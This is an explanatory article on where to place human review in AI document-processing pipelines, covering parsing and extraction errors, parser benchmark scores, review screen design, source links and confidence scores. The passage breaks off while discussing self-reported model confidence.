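# Human review checkpoints in AI document workflows: what to show the reviewer and how to use confidence scores

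## The document pipeline and the points where a person checks it

Organisations receive much of their information in documents such as invoices, insurance claims, contracts and medical records. Document-processing software turns these into data that other programs can use, such as an amount to pay or a diagnosis code to file. The software makes mistakes, so many organisations have people check part of its output before anyone acts on it. Vendors call this "human-in-the-loop" review. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview*, updated in June 2026, presents it as a way to limit the financial risk of wrong invoice amounts, billing addresses or loan amounts, with filters that reduce the number of documents people have to read.

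Checking everything would use up much of the time the software saves, so designers pick a few points where a person checks the output. The errors a reviewer can find and fix differ considerably between those points.

### From the page to the payment

An example invoice has three line items, at 1,250.00, 1,800.00 and 1,150.00. The subtotal is 4,200.00, tax at 20% adds 840.00, and the total is 5,040.00. Further down, the invoice gives a delivery date of 14 September and a due date of 14 October. The buyer wants software to book the invoice and pay it on time.

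The invoice arrives as a scan, a photograph or a PDF. The source page is the document as a person sees it, whatever the file format. Text recognition (optical character recognition, or OCR) turns the marks on that page into characters. A figure such as 1,800.00 is of little use until the software has tied it to the second row of a table and to the column headed "Amount". The next stage therefore builds a parsed representation, which is structured text with headings, tables and cells in reading order, and the later steps work on that. *FinixDoc* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the financial technology company Ant Group, uses "parsing" for both stages together, since current systems often do them at once.

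The software takes the items the buyer needs from the parsed representation. Each item, such as the total (5,040.00) or the due date (14 October), is an extracted value. A well-designed system stores a source link with every value, which points to the region of the page that the system reports as the value's origin. Many systems then add a reasoning step, which may compare the invoice with the purchase order or write a short summary for a manager. The last step is the action, in this case a payment of 5,040.00 on 14 October.

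Older systems run these stages as separate programs. Newer ones often use a vision-language model, which takes an image and an instruction and generates text. Some of these still produce an intermediate result that a person can inspect. For example, Wang and colleagues' system can output JSON (a structured data format) listing the category, box coordinates and text of every element on the page. It can also output Markdown, a lightly formatted transcript of the page in reading order, but this lacks the coordinates needed for a source link.

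Other systems skip the transcript. The buyer gives a vision-language model the invoice image and asks for the total and the due date. A reviewer who doubts the due date then has no transcript to show whether the model misread a date or picked the wrong one. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that can do both parsing, which requires a faithful and exhaustive reconstruction of the page, and extraction, which requires a selective answer to a particular request. An organisation can ask such a model for both a transcript and the extracted values, but the transcript is then a second piece of generated text, and the values may not agree with it.

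### Four ways to get the invoice wrong

Suppose text recognition misreads a digit, and the first line item on the invoice comes out as 1,260.00 instead of 1,250.00. The line items then add up to 4,210.00 against a subtotal of 4,200.00, so a simple sum exposes the error. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a study built around a set of test pages named PureDocBench, describes a case in which the parser GLM-OCR misread the total on a bill of lading, a shipping document, as USD 420,370.00 instead of USD 426,370.00 but got the amount in words right. Comparing the two amounts would reveal that error, but dates and invoice numbers have no comparable check.

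In a structural error, the characters may all be right but in the wrong place in the table. The parser might lose the row with 1,800.00, so that the amounts no longer add up to the total. It might also shift the descriptions by one row against the amounts, in which case the sum is still correct but the buyer books each amount under another item's heading. In the same study's example from a medical bill, HunyuanOCR dropped the cell with $3,845.00 from the total row and stretched the label beside it from five columns to six, so the row still looked complete.

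A selection error happens during extraction. The software reads both dates correctly but returns 14 September, the delivery date, as the due date. The source link leads to legible text that matches the value exactly, and every sum is correct. Only someone who reads the label beside the date or knows the payment terms will notice the error.

The last type is the rule error, in which the software reads a value correctly but uses it where the accounting rules don't allow it. The software books the total of 5,040.00 as the cost of the goods, but the buyer reclaims the tax, so under its rules the cost is 4,200.00. The page doesn't show this error, so a reviewer needs both the page and the rule to find it.

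### What parser scores say in 2026

Public tests of parsers cover misread characters and structural errors. They do not touch selection errors or rule errors. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) calls OmniDocBench the most widely adopted of these tests; version 1.6 has 1,651 PDF pages of ten document types. Its overall score is the mean of three parts:

overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score] / 3

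Text edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the text's length. The table score compares the structure of a table and the contents of its cells. Developers have revised the test more than once, and the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that scores are comparable only within one version.

The best parsers get close to the maximum score on version 1.6. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* lists TeleOCR at 96.87, Xiaomi's own model at 96.83 and OvisOCR2 at 96.58, all of them small specialist models. General-purpose models score lower in the same comparison, with Gemini 3 Pro at 92.91 and GPT-5.2 at 86.59, though newer models in both lines are now available.

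Results differ on harder pages. Wild-OmniDocBench consists of documents recaptured in physical scenes, with glare, blur and slanted views. PureDocBench has 1,475 generated pages from ten domains, including financial invoices and medical records. Each page has a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version that went through a phone camera, a photocopier or a compressed screenshot. Eight specialist parsers appear in all of these tests, and the table shows the five with the highest OmniDocBench scores. The first two columns come from the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, and the last two come from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*.

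| Parser | OmniDocBench v1.6 | Wild-OmniDocBench | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 96.87 | 88.53 | 87.16 | 69.08 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.58 | 87.91 | 81.53 | 66.49 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.33 | 87.36 | 64.46 | 54.24 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 95.75 | 87.33 | 75.87 | 62.56 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.22 | 85.08 | 68.65 | 58.31 |

The five models score within 1.7 points of one another on OmniDocBench but almost 23 points apart on the clean pages of PureDocBench. A high score on OmniDocBench, the older test, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on a new set of documents. It is unclear why the gap is so wide. PureDocBench uses newly generated content, partly to avoid pages that were in the models' training data, but it also has a different mix of pages. Across the 58 models in that study, GLM-5.3-Flash has the highest average over the three versions, at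 79.69, and the mean is 63.84. General-purpose models hold up better on the real captures, where Gemini 3.6 Flash leads with 75.73 and Claude Opus 5 follows with 75.27.

None of these figures measures the share of values that are correct. One wrong digit on a page of 1,000 characters lowers the text part of the score by 0.1 points and the overall score by about 0.03, even if the digit belongs to the amount payable. Zu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *P2TPO* that two outputs for the same page can score about the same when one has lost a table and the other has a corrupted formula. Those two errors have very different consequences for someone paying invoices.

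Xiaomi's test of field extraction is closer to what a document workflow needs. The model has to return named values, and the score counts exact matches after some normalisation. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* gives a score of 59.09% on this test for the model that scores 96.83 on OmniDocBench. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Xiaomi built the test itself, the documents differ and the measure is stricter. But a leaderboard score of 97 does not mean that three values in a hundred are wrong, and an organisation has to measure that error rate on its own documents.

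### Why fluent errors are harder to spot

Traditional recognition software works character by character. When it misreads a word, the result is often visibly wrong ("lnv0ice"), and a reviewer can spot it at a glance or with a spelling check. A vision-language model generates text that is likely given the image and the surrounding words, so its mistakes tend to be plausible text.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested whether systems that transcribe page images silently correct the text. The researchers took 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters and rendered the results as fully legible page images. A faithful system would transcribe "prbolem" as "prbolem". They then classified the errors that 15 systems made on the altered words. For English words with scrambled letters, silently restoring the ordinary word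 accounted for none of the errors made by the two traditional programs, 27.35% of those made by Qwen3.5-4B and 58.63% of those made by olmOCR-2-7B. The share was also 0% for Gemini-3-Flash, so not all vision-language models do this. Qwen3-VL-4B also made 7.3 times as many errors on the unaltered words of a scrambled page as on a clean page.

This result may apply less to the amounts on an invoice than to supplier names and item descriptions, which are similar to the words in this test. An amount has no dictionary spelling to drift towards.

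Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested older and newer text-recognition systems on 175 scanned archive pages from Uruguay's dictatorship period. The newer systems did better on the usual measure, the share of wrong characters. The median page had 1.72% wrong with Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode and 5.74% with docTR, the best of the traditional programs, though a few pages where Qwen failed badly raised its mean to 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%. But the vision-language models replaced one person's name with another's and one country with another, even on clearly legible lines. They also added names to lists. Most of them produced plausible words for patches with no readable text, although the prompt asked them to mark such text as illegible. Gardella and colleagues use "hallucination" only for text that the page does not support or even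 contradicts, and "recognition error" for mistakes such as reading an e as a c. They give examples of hallucinations but no frequencies.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic books. Accuracy alone did not separate the two families of software, and a recogniser trained on similar books did at least as well as every vision-language model. But when the vision-language models got a word wrong, they more often produced a real word, and the researchers warn that unsupported substitutions may be hard to detect.

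Readers did not look for the errors in any of the three studies, so the claim that fluent errors are harder to spot is an inference from their form. The inference is strong for names and descriptions. For figures, old and new software differ less in this respect, because 1,260.00 looks as plausible as 1,250.00 whichever program produced it. In both cases, checking that the output makes sense is not enough, and the reviewer has to compare it with the source page.

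### Three kinds of checkpoint

At the most common checkpoint, a person reviews flagged values, which are those with a confidence score below a threshold the organisation sets. The system accepts the rest without human review (automatic acceptance). The confidence score is a number the system gives each value to estimate how likely it is to be right. The score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 95% of the values scored 0.95 are right.

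This review usually happens after extraction, where a person can correct the due date but fixes only one value at a time. It can also happen directly after parsing, where restoring the lost table row fixes every value that later steps take from the table. At either stage, the review misses any wrong value with a high score. If the score reflects only legibility, it will be high for the wrongly chosen delivery date.

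In compulsory sign-off, a named person approves every document of a given kind, such as every payment above 5,000.00, regardless of its confidence scores. The natural place for this is just before the action. This is the best place to find a rule error, because the person can still stop the payment and has the values, the proposed booking and the accounting rules to hand. Correcting errors takes more work at this stage, because a wrong date has to go back to extraction and everything computed from it has to be run again. Sign-off is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

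To sample accepted output, someone randomly selects values that nobody has looked at and compares each with the source page. If this happens before the payment run, the errors in the sample can still be fixed. More often it happens afterwards, and the buyer can only ask for a refund or correct the books. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how many errors get through. An organisation can combine the three, as Wang and colleagues do when they sort pages into automatic acceptance, spot-checks and mandatory review to produce training data.

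A document-processing package from Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a working example of the first kind. AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review* recommends a starting confidence threshold of 0.8. If a field scores below the threshold, the document goes on a list of pending reviews, and a reviewer claims the document from there. The screen shows the page image on the left and editable fields on the right. Boxes on the image mark where each field is, in green if its score meets the threshold and red if it doesn't. The reviewer corrects the values and marks each section of the document as complete. An administrator can skip all remaining sections, and the system records who did so. A buyer who makes payments based on this output has to decide whether to pay when a review was skipped, as they would when it was completed.

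In this design, a document enters the reviewers' list only if at least one field falls below the threshold. The system stores corrections but doesn't update the summary until someone presses a button to reprocess the document. If a reviewer changes the due date from 14 September to 14 October, the manager may still see the September date in the summary. AWS advises spot-checking completed reviews, which tests the reviewers but leaves the automatically accepted documents unexamined.

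A few measures show where the errors are. In a hypothetical month, a system extracts 10,000 values. It accepts 9,000 automatically, of which 45 are wrong, and sends 1,000 to reviewers, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers correct 80 of these 100, a catch rate of 80%. The 20 wrong values they accept are missed errors. They also change 5 values that were right, and these are false corrections. That leaves 45 + 20 + 5 = 70 wrong values, a residual error rate of 0.7%.

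An organisation can measure the catch rate by putting seeded errors, which are known wrong values, into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers mark. This test doesn't cover the 45 wrong values that were accepted without review. Because reviewers never see those, even flawless reviewers would only reduce the 70 wrong values to 45. A random sample of 200 accepted values would contain, on average, one of the 45.

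## Choosing what the reviewer sees

A review screen can show three versions of the example invoice: the source page, the parsed representation and the extracted values. The choice among them limits which errors even a careful reviewer can find.

For most document work, it is probably best to show the source page beside the extracted values, with each value linked to its place on the page and the matching piece of the parsed representation one click away. The reviewer needs the page because it is the only version that can't contain errors introduced by the software. The parsed representation is useful for repairs, since many errors start there. This recommendation rests mostly on reasoning about where errors arise. No experiment seems to compare the three views directly, and most studies of review screens measure speed, agreement or trust rather than the share of errors people catch.

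### Which view exposes which error

The table shows whether a reviewer could find each of the four errors on the example invoice under four arrangements. It omits showing only the source page, because a reviewer needs some output to compare with it.

| Error | Values only | Parsed representation and values | Source page and values | All three, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit (1,260.00 for 1,250.00) | Only if a sum fails | Only if a sum fails | Yes, by comparing digits | Yes, and the reviewer can see that text recognition caused it |
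| Lost table row (1,800.00) | Only if a sum fails | Only if a sum fails | Yes, by comparing line items | Yes, and the reviewer can restore the row |
| Delivery date returned as due date | Only with knowledge of the payment terms | Yes, by reading the label | Yes, by reading the label | Yes, and the link leads to the label |
| Tax booked as part of the cost | Only with the booking and the rule | Only with the booking and the rule | Only with the booking and the rule | Only with the booking and the rule |

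A reviewer who sees only the values can judge whether they are plausible and add up. Software checks the arithmetic more reliably, so this reviewer contributes little beyond background knowledge, such as knowing that a supplier always allows 30 days for payment.

The parsed representation doesn't give the reviewer independent evidence about the first two errors. The value 1,260.00 came from the parsed table, so finding it there doesn't show whether it matches the page. A parsed table can also look complete when it isn't, as HunyuanOCR's version of the medical bill did. The parsed representation does help with the wrong date, provided the parser kept the words "Delivery date" next to 14 September.

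For the rule error, a sign-off screen should also show the proposed booking and the accounting rule next to the total.

If the descriptions in a parsed table have shifted by one row, the mistake is hard to find because the totals still add up and the table is well formed. The reviewer can find it only by comparing the table with the page row by row. This is slow for a long table, but it is easier if the two are side by side with their rows in the same order.

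### Following the lost row

Suppose the parser drops the row with 1,800.00, and the software calculates the amount payable from the line items. It adds 1,250.00 and 1,150.00 to get 2,400.00, adds 480.00 in tax and proposes a payment of 2,880.00.

A reviewer who sees only the parsed representation sees a tidy two-row table. If the parser kept the printed subtotal of 4,200.00, the reviewer can work out that 1,800.00 is missing, but not how many items are missing or what they were. If the parser also lost the bottom of the table, including the subtotal, the reviewer sees no sign of an error.

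A reviewer who sees the page and the proposed total will probably notice that the page has 5,040.00 where the software has 2,880.00. The obvious response is to type in 5,040.00, which corrects the payment but leaves only two line items in the books and a smaller order in the manager's summary. The reviewer may well conclude that the software misread the total when it actually missed a row, and it may miss a row in the same way on next month's invoice from the same supplier.

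With all three views linked, the reviewer can select 2,880.00 and see that it comes from the two amounts in a two-row table, while the page shows three rows. The reviewer adds the missing row and the software reruns the later steps, correcting the subtotal to 4,200.00, the tax to 840.00 and the total to 5,040.00. These corrections depend on the rerun, and the AWS package leaves the old summary in place until someone asks for reprocessing.

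A lost row is harder to catch if the software copies the printed total instead of calculating it. The total is then 5,040.00, its source link is correct, and a reviewer who checks only that value finds nothing wrong. Source links don't reveal the lost row because they run from extracted values to the page, and that row has no extracted value. Outlining every region of the page that produced a value can help. The row with 1,800.00 would then be the only one in the table without an outline.

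### For and against showing the parsed representation

Some evidence suggests that a good parsed representation matters to those later steps. Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, describe an invoice-processing system that extracts values with a language model and sends doubtful documents to people. They added its components one at a time and tested each version on 100 documents. When the language model read the PDF directly, 60% of the documents had every required field right. A classifier and a step that separates the documents in a batch raised this to 72.5%, and the parser raised it to 90.0%. Since 72.5% of 100 documents is not a whole number, the figures must be averages of some kind. The parser's gain of 17.5 percentage points was the largest from any single component, but the test was small, and the gain from any component depends on what is already in place.

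The same system is meant to send corrections back to the step where the error arose. Corrections about layout, such as a misread table structure, change the parser's configuration, and corrections about meaning change the extraction instructions. The system also applies corrections to similar documents already in the queue. But reviewers edit only the extracted values, so someone or something has to infer from a changed value which step caused the error. If reviewers could edit the parsed table, much of that guesswork would be unnecessary. Passing corrections on also risks spreading a false one to other documents before anyone notices.

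The strongest argument against relying on the parsed representation is that it contains every error made in earlier steps. It also gives reviewers more to read. This is manageable for a one-page invoice, but parsing a 40-page contract adds another 40 pages, which most reviewers would find barely readable as JSON. The text a model receives can also differ from what a person sees on the page, so checking one does not replace checking the other.

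A vision-language model that extracts values directly from the page image has no parsed representation to show, so the reviewer has to work from the page and the values. Restoring a missing row in a separate transcript won't change the extracted total. The organisation can, however, run the extraction again with the corrected table as input, which in effect adds the missing parsing stage.

Reviewers have less to read when they see only the relevant part of a document. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) describes ELICIT, a tool that takes this approach with criminal justice records. Several automatic methods each look for a relevant passage and suggest an answer, such as the sex of the victim. The reviewer sees the suggested answers with short snippets of text, picks one, and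 can open a longer passage if the snippet isn't enough. The researchers report precision comparable to manual annotation in a fraction of the time. Saving time matters in this field, where a forensic psychologist had needed over 600 hours to annotate 24 online chats by hand.

Precision here is the share of recorded answers that are right, so it doesn't count facts that nobody recorded. Butcher and colleagues rate this way of working lower for recall, the share of the facts in the document that end up in the data. A reviewer who reads only retrieved passages can't find what the retrieval step missed. Similarly, if an invoice review screen showed only a small crop of the page for each extracted value, the reviewer wouldn't see a table row that the extraction had missed.

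### Source links and how often they are right

There are two common ways to produce a source link. The first uses the position of each word on the page, which text recognition usually records. If the extraction step picks a piece of recognised text, the value can keep that text's coordinates. The second is to ask a model to name the region or table cell that supports its answer. The model produces this link separately from the value, so the link can be wrong even when the value is right.

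*VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second method on tables. Open vision-language models received a table with row and column labels, a question and the correct answer, and had to give the coordinates of the cells that supported the answer. The test used 200 tables in each of three formats. A separate test measured how often the models could answer the questions themselves. The figures below are averages over three prompt styles and four models, each with about 4 billion parameters.

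| Table format | Question answered correctly | Right cell | Right row | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 48.7% | 33.9% | 61.0% | 44.2% |
| Markdown | 55.1% | 25.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| JSON | 55.2% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 26.2% |

The models answered about half of the questions correctly in every format, but even when they had the answer, they usually pointed to the wrong cell. Larger models did better. The best result was 70.1% on images, from Qwen3-VL-32B with step-by-step prompting, and the same model reached 59.0% on Markdown. Strangely, models of every size scored about 1.5% or less on JSON. Alqurnawi and colleagues attribute this to JSON's lack of visual structure, but a mismatch in how the models counted rows could also explain part of it. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can't locate cells in JSON at all.

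These numbers may understate what a buyer could get today, because the study covers only open models of up to 38 billion parameters and its tables have nested headings, which most invoices lack. But the test was easier than real work in one way, since the models had the correct answer.

For images and Markdown, the models found the right row more often than the right column. On an invoice, a link to the right row but the wrong column would show the reviewer the unit price or the quantity instead of the amount. The reviewer could then replace a correctly extracted amount with a wrong one. The reviewer also couldn't rely on the models' own confidence to catch such errors. When Alqurnawi and colleagues asked the models how sure they were of the cells they had chosen in images, the average answer corresponded to about 81%, although only a third of the choices were right.

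An organisation should therefore prefer links that come from text recognition. If it has to use model-generated links, software can at least check whether the text in the linked region matches the extracted value, and hide the link if it doesn't. This would catch most links to the wrong column, but it wouldn't catch the wrong due date, because the linked region does contain 14 September.

The link must include the words "Delivery date" as well as the date itself to expose that error. In *DIAGRAMS*, Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for questions about charts, maps and diagrams. They want the selection to include every region needed to reach the answer, not just the one that contains it. In their tool, a model proposes the regions, and reviewers keep, remove or add to them.

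Across six datasets, the model proposed 60,553 regions and reviewers kept 51,709 (85.4%). Reviewers also added 16,964 regions, so the model had found only 75.3% of the final set. It found 99.0% of the regions reviewers wanted on infographics, but only 42.2% on charts. Most of the added regions were ones the dataset had already marked but the model had not proposed. Starting from the model's proposals may have made reviewers more likely to accept them, so the agreement could overstate how good the proposals were. Iyengar and colleagues didn't measure whether the tool saved time.

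An organisation can measure the quality of its own links. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes two figures for this:

evidence coverage = required fields with a valid source link / all required fields

evidence precision = links that overlap the correct region sufficiently / all links supplied

If a system has to extract ten fields from the invoice, supplies links for nine and gets eight of those right, its evidence precision is 8/9, or about 89%. To measure this, someone first has to mark the correct regions on a sample of pages. Those regions should include the field labels, because otherwise a link that cuts off "Delivery date" counts as correct.

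### The evidence packet

Lonkar also proposes that every value should come with an evidence packet, a compact record of what the reviewer needs in order to confirm or reject it. The packet contains the extracted value and the text exactly as printed, the region of the page, the rule that converted the printed text into the stored value, the position in a table or another association, the confidence score, and the result of any consistency check. For the wrong due date on the example invoice, a packet might look like this (the score is invented):

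| Part of the packet | Content |
|---|---|
| Extracted value | Due date: 14 September |
| Text as printed | 14 September |
| Region | Crop of the page around the date |
| Conversion rule | Day and month name to calendar date |
| Association | Beside the label "Delivery date" |
| Confidence score | 0.97 |
| Check result | Passed: the due date is later than the invoice date |

Only one of the seven lines, the association, shows the error. A reviewer in a hurry might see the matching text, the high score and the passed check, and accept the value. The order and size of these items on the screen therefore matter. For dates, the label should probably be next to the value and the score further away.

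The conversion rule has its own line because a system can read a value correctly and still store it wrongly. In one of Lonkar's examples, a bank statement shows a payroll payment as (480,000.00), where the parentheses mean that money went out. Suppose the system stores it as a positive amount. If the parentheses are missing from the recorded text, the software misread the page. If they are there but the conversion rule didn't make the amount negative, the rule failed. If the text and the rule are both correct, the software may have assigned the amount to the wrong column. These faults need different repairs, and a reviewer who sees only 480,000.00 can't tell which one occurred.

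For the same reason, Lonkar wants systems to store three things separately: the text as printed, the converted value, and the business meaning, such as whether an amount is a debit or a credit. A European invoice might have "1.250,00 EUR", which a system should convert to one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. If it keeps only the converted number, a reviewer who suspects a misplaced decimal point has to go back to the page for every such amount. The reviewer should also be able to reject the system's interpretation without erasing the original evidence, so that a second person can review the case.

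Lonkar states that the packet's requirements are design specifications and that the paper contains no user study or deployment. The packet is also a lot to read. At seven items per value, the hypothetical month with 1,000 values under review would require 7,000 items, most of which would confirm correct values. A reasonable compromise, though it also appears to be untested, is to show the value, the crop and the label by default and keep the rest behind a click.

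### What happened when people used such views

Most buyers would find the review screen that Gosmar and Zenezini describe fairly familiar. It shows the document beside the extracted values in JSON and highlights fields with low confidence scores. Reviewing a flagged document takes about 45 seconds on average, compared with about 120 seconds for processing the same invoices entirely by hand. Both figures come from the developers, who don't explain how they measured them. The comparison is also between checking a document and typing in all its data, so it doesn't show whether this screen is better than another.

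The 45 seconds are a poor basis for a staffing plan. Gosmar and Zenezini project their results to 100,000 invoices a year, of which people review 15%. At 45 seconds each, those 15,000 reviews take about 188 hours. Yet the same projection assigns five full-time employees to this work, or roughly 8,800 hours at 220 eight-hour days a year. They say their staffing figures include overhead beyond document handling, but overhead alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 times. Either the review involves much more than the time on the screen, or the two figures are inconsistent.

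The study offers rough evidence that the reviewers corrected errors. On the 100 test documents, the share with every field right rose from 92.5% with automatic checks to 98.5% with human corrections, so about 80% of the faulty documents ended up correct. That figure is not the share of errors reviewers caught among those they saw, because some of the remaining errors may never have reached a reviewer and the system also learned from corrections along the way.

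A pilot in medical research reports a much larger saving. Researchers who write systematic reviews must read many full articles to decide which meet their criteria. The system in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2025) splits each article into passages of a few sentences and highlights those closest to a criterion, such as the population studied. A language model then judges each highlighted passage and gives a short reason. Screening time fell from about 20 minutes to under one minute per article. The human reviewers agreed with each other in 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

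Agreement doesn't show that the reviewers were right, though, because two people who read the same highlighted passages can easily agree on the same mistake. All 16 test articles also belonged in the review, so the test couldn't show whether people would accept one that didn't. On its own, the system found that only 8 of the 16 met all four criteria. As with the lost row, a reviewer who spends less than a minute on an article will rarely find evidence that the system failed to highlight.

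*Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) reports a study from Thomson Reuters Labs, the research group of a large legal publisher. Participants reviewed machine-written summaries of legal documents with two kinds of highlights in the source text, or with none. One kind used the model's attention scores, internal weights that indicate how much each part of the input contributed while the model was writing. The other used a separate method of attributing the summary to its source. The paper reports that participants were significantly faster with the attention-based highlights but not with the other kind. Highlighting the source doesn't automatically save time, so an organisation that adds source links should measure whether its own links do.

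The second study, *Human-in-the-Loop Information Extraction Increases Efficiency and Trust*, is a case study by Schleith, Hoffmann and colleagues. It found that a system in which people helped create the extraction rules and then applied them could beat less transparent systems on total time and on how much people trusted it. The time result is encouraging because it covers the whole task. Higher trust is harder to interpret. It is useful if the system deserves it, but a reviewer who trusts a screen more may check it less.

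Linking to shorter source passages seems to help reviewers. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a method that selects the relevant pieces of the source documents before writing a text, so that each statement comes with its source. The resulting references were far shorter than those of other methods, and people needed almost 50% less time to check the facts. They were checking written text, which is closer to the manager's summary than to the invoice total. For the invoice, the result suggests linking to a line rather than a whole page, as long as the highlighted region still includes the label.

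*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people reject a wrong output, which none of the results above show, although its experiment used general-knowledge questions instead of documents. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI system that was wrong half the time. The system's answer came with an explanation, links to three web sources, both or neither. Because each question had only two possible answers, a participant who disagreed with the system either caught an error or made a false correction by rejecting a right answer.

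| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources only | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right. Participants could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated the justification 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Showing sources alone gave the best result for wrong answers, and adding an explanation undid most of the benefit.

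The better display overall depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of the system's answers that are right, participants who saw only sources were correct 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p) percent of the time, and those who saw both were correct 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p) percent of the time. Showing both is therefore better when p is above 0.57, and showing sources alone is better when it is below. In the hypothetical month, 90% of the values sent to reviewers were right, which would favour showing both.

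That result does not apply directly to invoices. At p = 0.9, participants who saw both would be right about 74% of the time, while accepting every answer would give 90%. They rejected many right answers because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Someone with the invoice in front of them has much less reason to reject a correct total, so leaving out the explanation probably does less harm. A model-written sentence about why 14 September is the due date would give the reviewer one more plausible claim to believe. It seems safer to show the page first and the explanation only on request.

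Contradictions in the explanations did help. One wrong answer, for instance, claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and they belonged to particular questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Still, if the line items on an invoice come to 2,400.00 and the printed subtotal is 4,200.00, the screen should show the reviewer both figures, because showing only one removes a useful warning.

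Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened at least one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none, although those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The click rate was 25.8% in this online experiment, but 63.8% in an earlier study in which 16 participants talked through their work during the session. An organisation that watches people try out a new review screen may therefore see far more checking than it will get later. When a value comes up for review, the source page should already be open at the right place, with the label in view, so that the reviewer doesn't have to click to see the evidence.

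## Giving each value a confidence score

A reviewer sees a wrong due date only if the system gives it a low score or sends every invoice to a person. The score is based on a signal, such as how clear the print is or whether the amounts add up to the total, and each signal detects some errors and misses others.

For invoices, the best starting point is probably to check the amounts with arithmetic and to compare the output of two different readers for names, dates and reference numbers, which aren't part of any sum. A model's self-reported confidence adds little. Whichever signals an organisation uses, it has to compare the scores with results on its own documents before it can treat 0.95 as a 95% chance that a value is correct.

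The table applies seven signals to the four errors on the example invoice. The entries follow from how each signal works, not from a test.

| Signal | Misread digit (1,260.00) | Lost row (1,800.00) | Delivery date returned as due date | Tax booked as part of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition-engine score | Often, if the print is poor | No | No | No |
| Token probabilities | Sometimes | Rarely | If the model wavered between the dates | If the model wavered over the booking |
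| Model's stated confidence | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Agreement between readings | If the readings differ | If some readings keep the row | If some readings pick the other date | If the bookings differ |
| Match with the source text | Only against a separate transcription | No | No | No |
| Arithmetic and consistency checks | Yes | Yes, if the subtotal comes from the page | Only with the payment terms | Only with the accounting rule |
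| Trained error detector | If it learned from similar errors | Doubtful | If it learned from similar errors | Only if its training covered bookings |

Most of these signals miss the lost row for the same reason source links do: it has no extracted value.

### Recognition scores and token probabilities

A text-recognition engine compares the marks in a small area of the page with the characters it can recognize and scores each possible match. The best match's score becomes the character's score, and the engine combines these into a score for the word or line. A smudged 5 that could be a 6 should score low. But the score can't reflect an error made in a later step, such as picking the wrong date as the due date. Engines also scale their scores differently, so 0.9 from one product may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

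A vision-language model generates text in short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose an amount takes four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.70 and 0.99. The system has to turn these into one score. With a review threshold of 0.8, which AWS suggests as a starting point, whether anyone checks the amount depends on how the system calculates that score.

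| Way of combining | Score | Sent to a person at a threshold of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.67 | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.70 | Yes |
| Mean | 0.92 | No |

The product of the token probabilities is the model's probability of generating exactly this string. It falls as values get longer. A supplier name of 20 tokens at 0.98 each also comes to 0.67, although no single token is doubtful. The mean can stay high even when one digit has a low probability. For amounts and dates the minimum seems the safest choice, since one wrong token makes the whole value wrong. In the due date, for example, "14 September" and "14 October" begin with the same token, so uncertainty between them would lower only the month's probability.

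Token probabilities can make a confidence score too low or too high. A correct value may score low because the model splits the probability between two formats, such as "1,250.00" and "1250.00". If the parser misread the amount as 1,260.00, the extraction step may copy the error with a probability close to 1. Any sign of uncertainty would be in the parser's token probabilities, so the system should store them and pass them on with the value.

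### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one in the prompt. The model then generates both the value and its confidence as text, with the confidence given as a number or a label such as "high". This stated confidence can be far too high, as it was in the test of source links.

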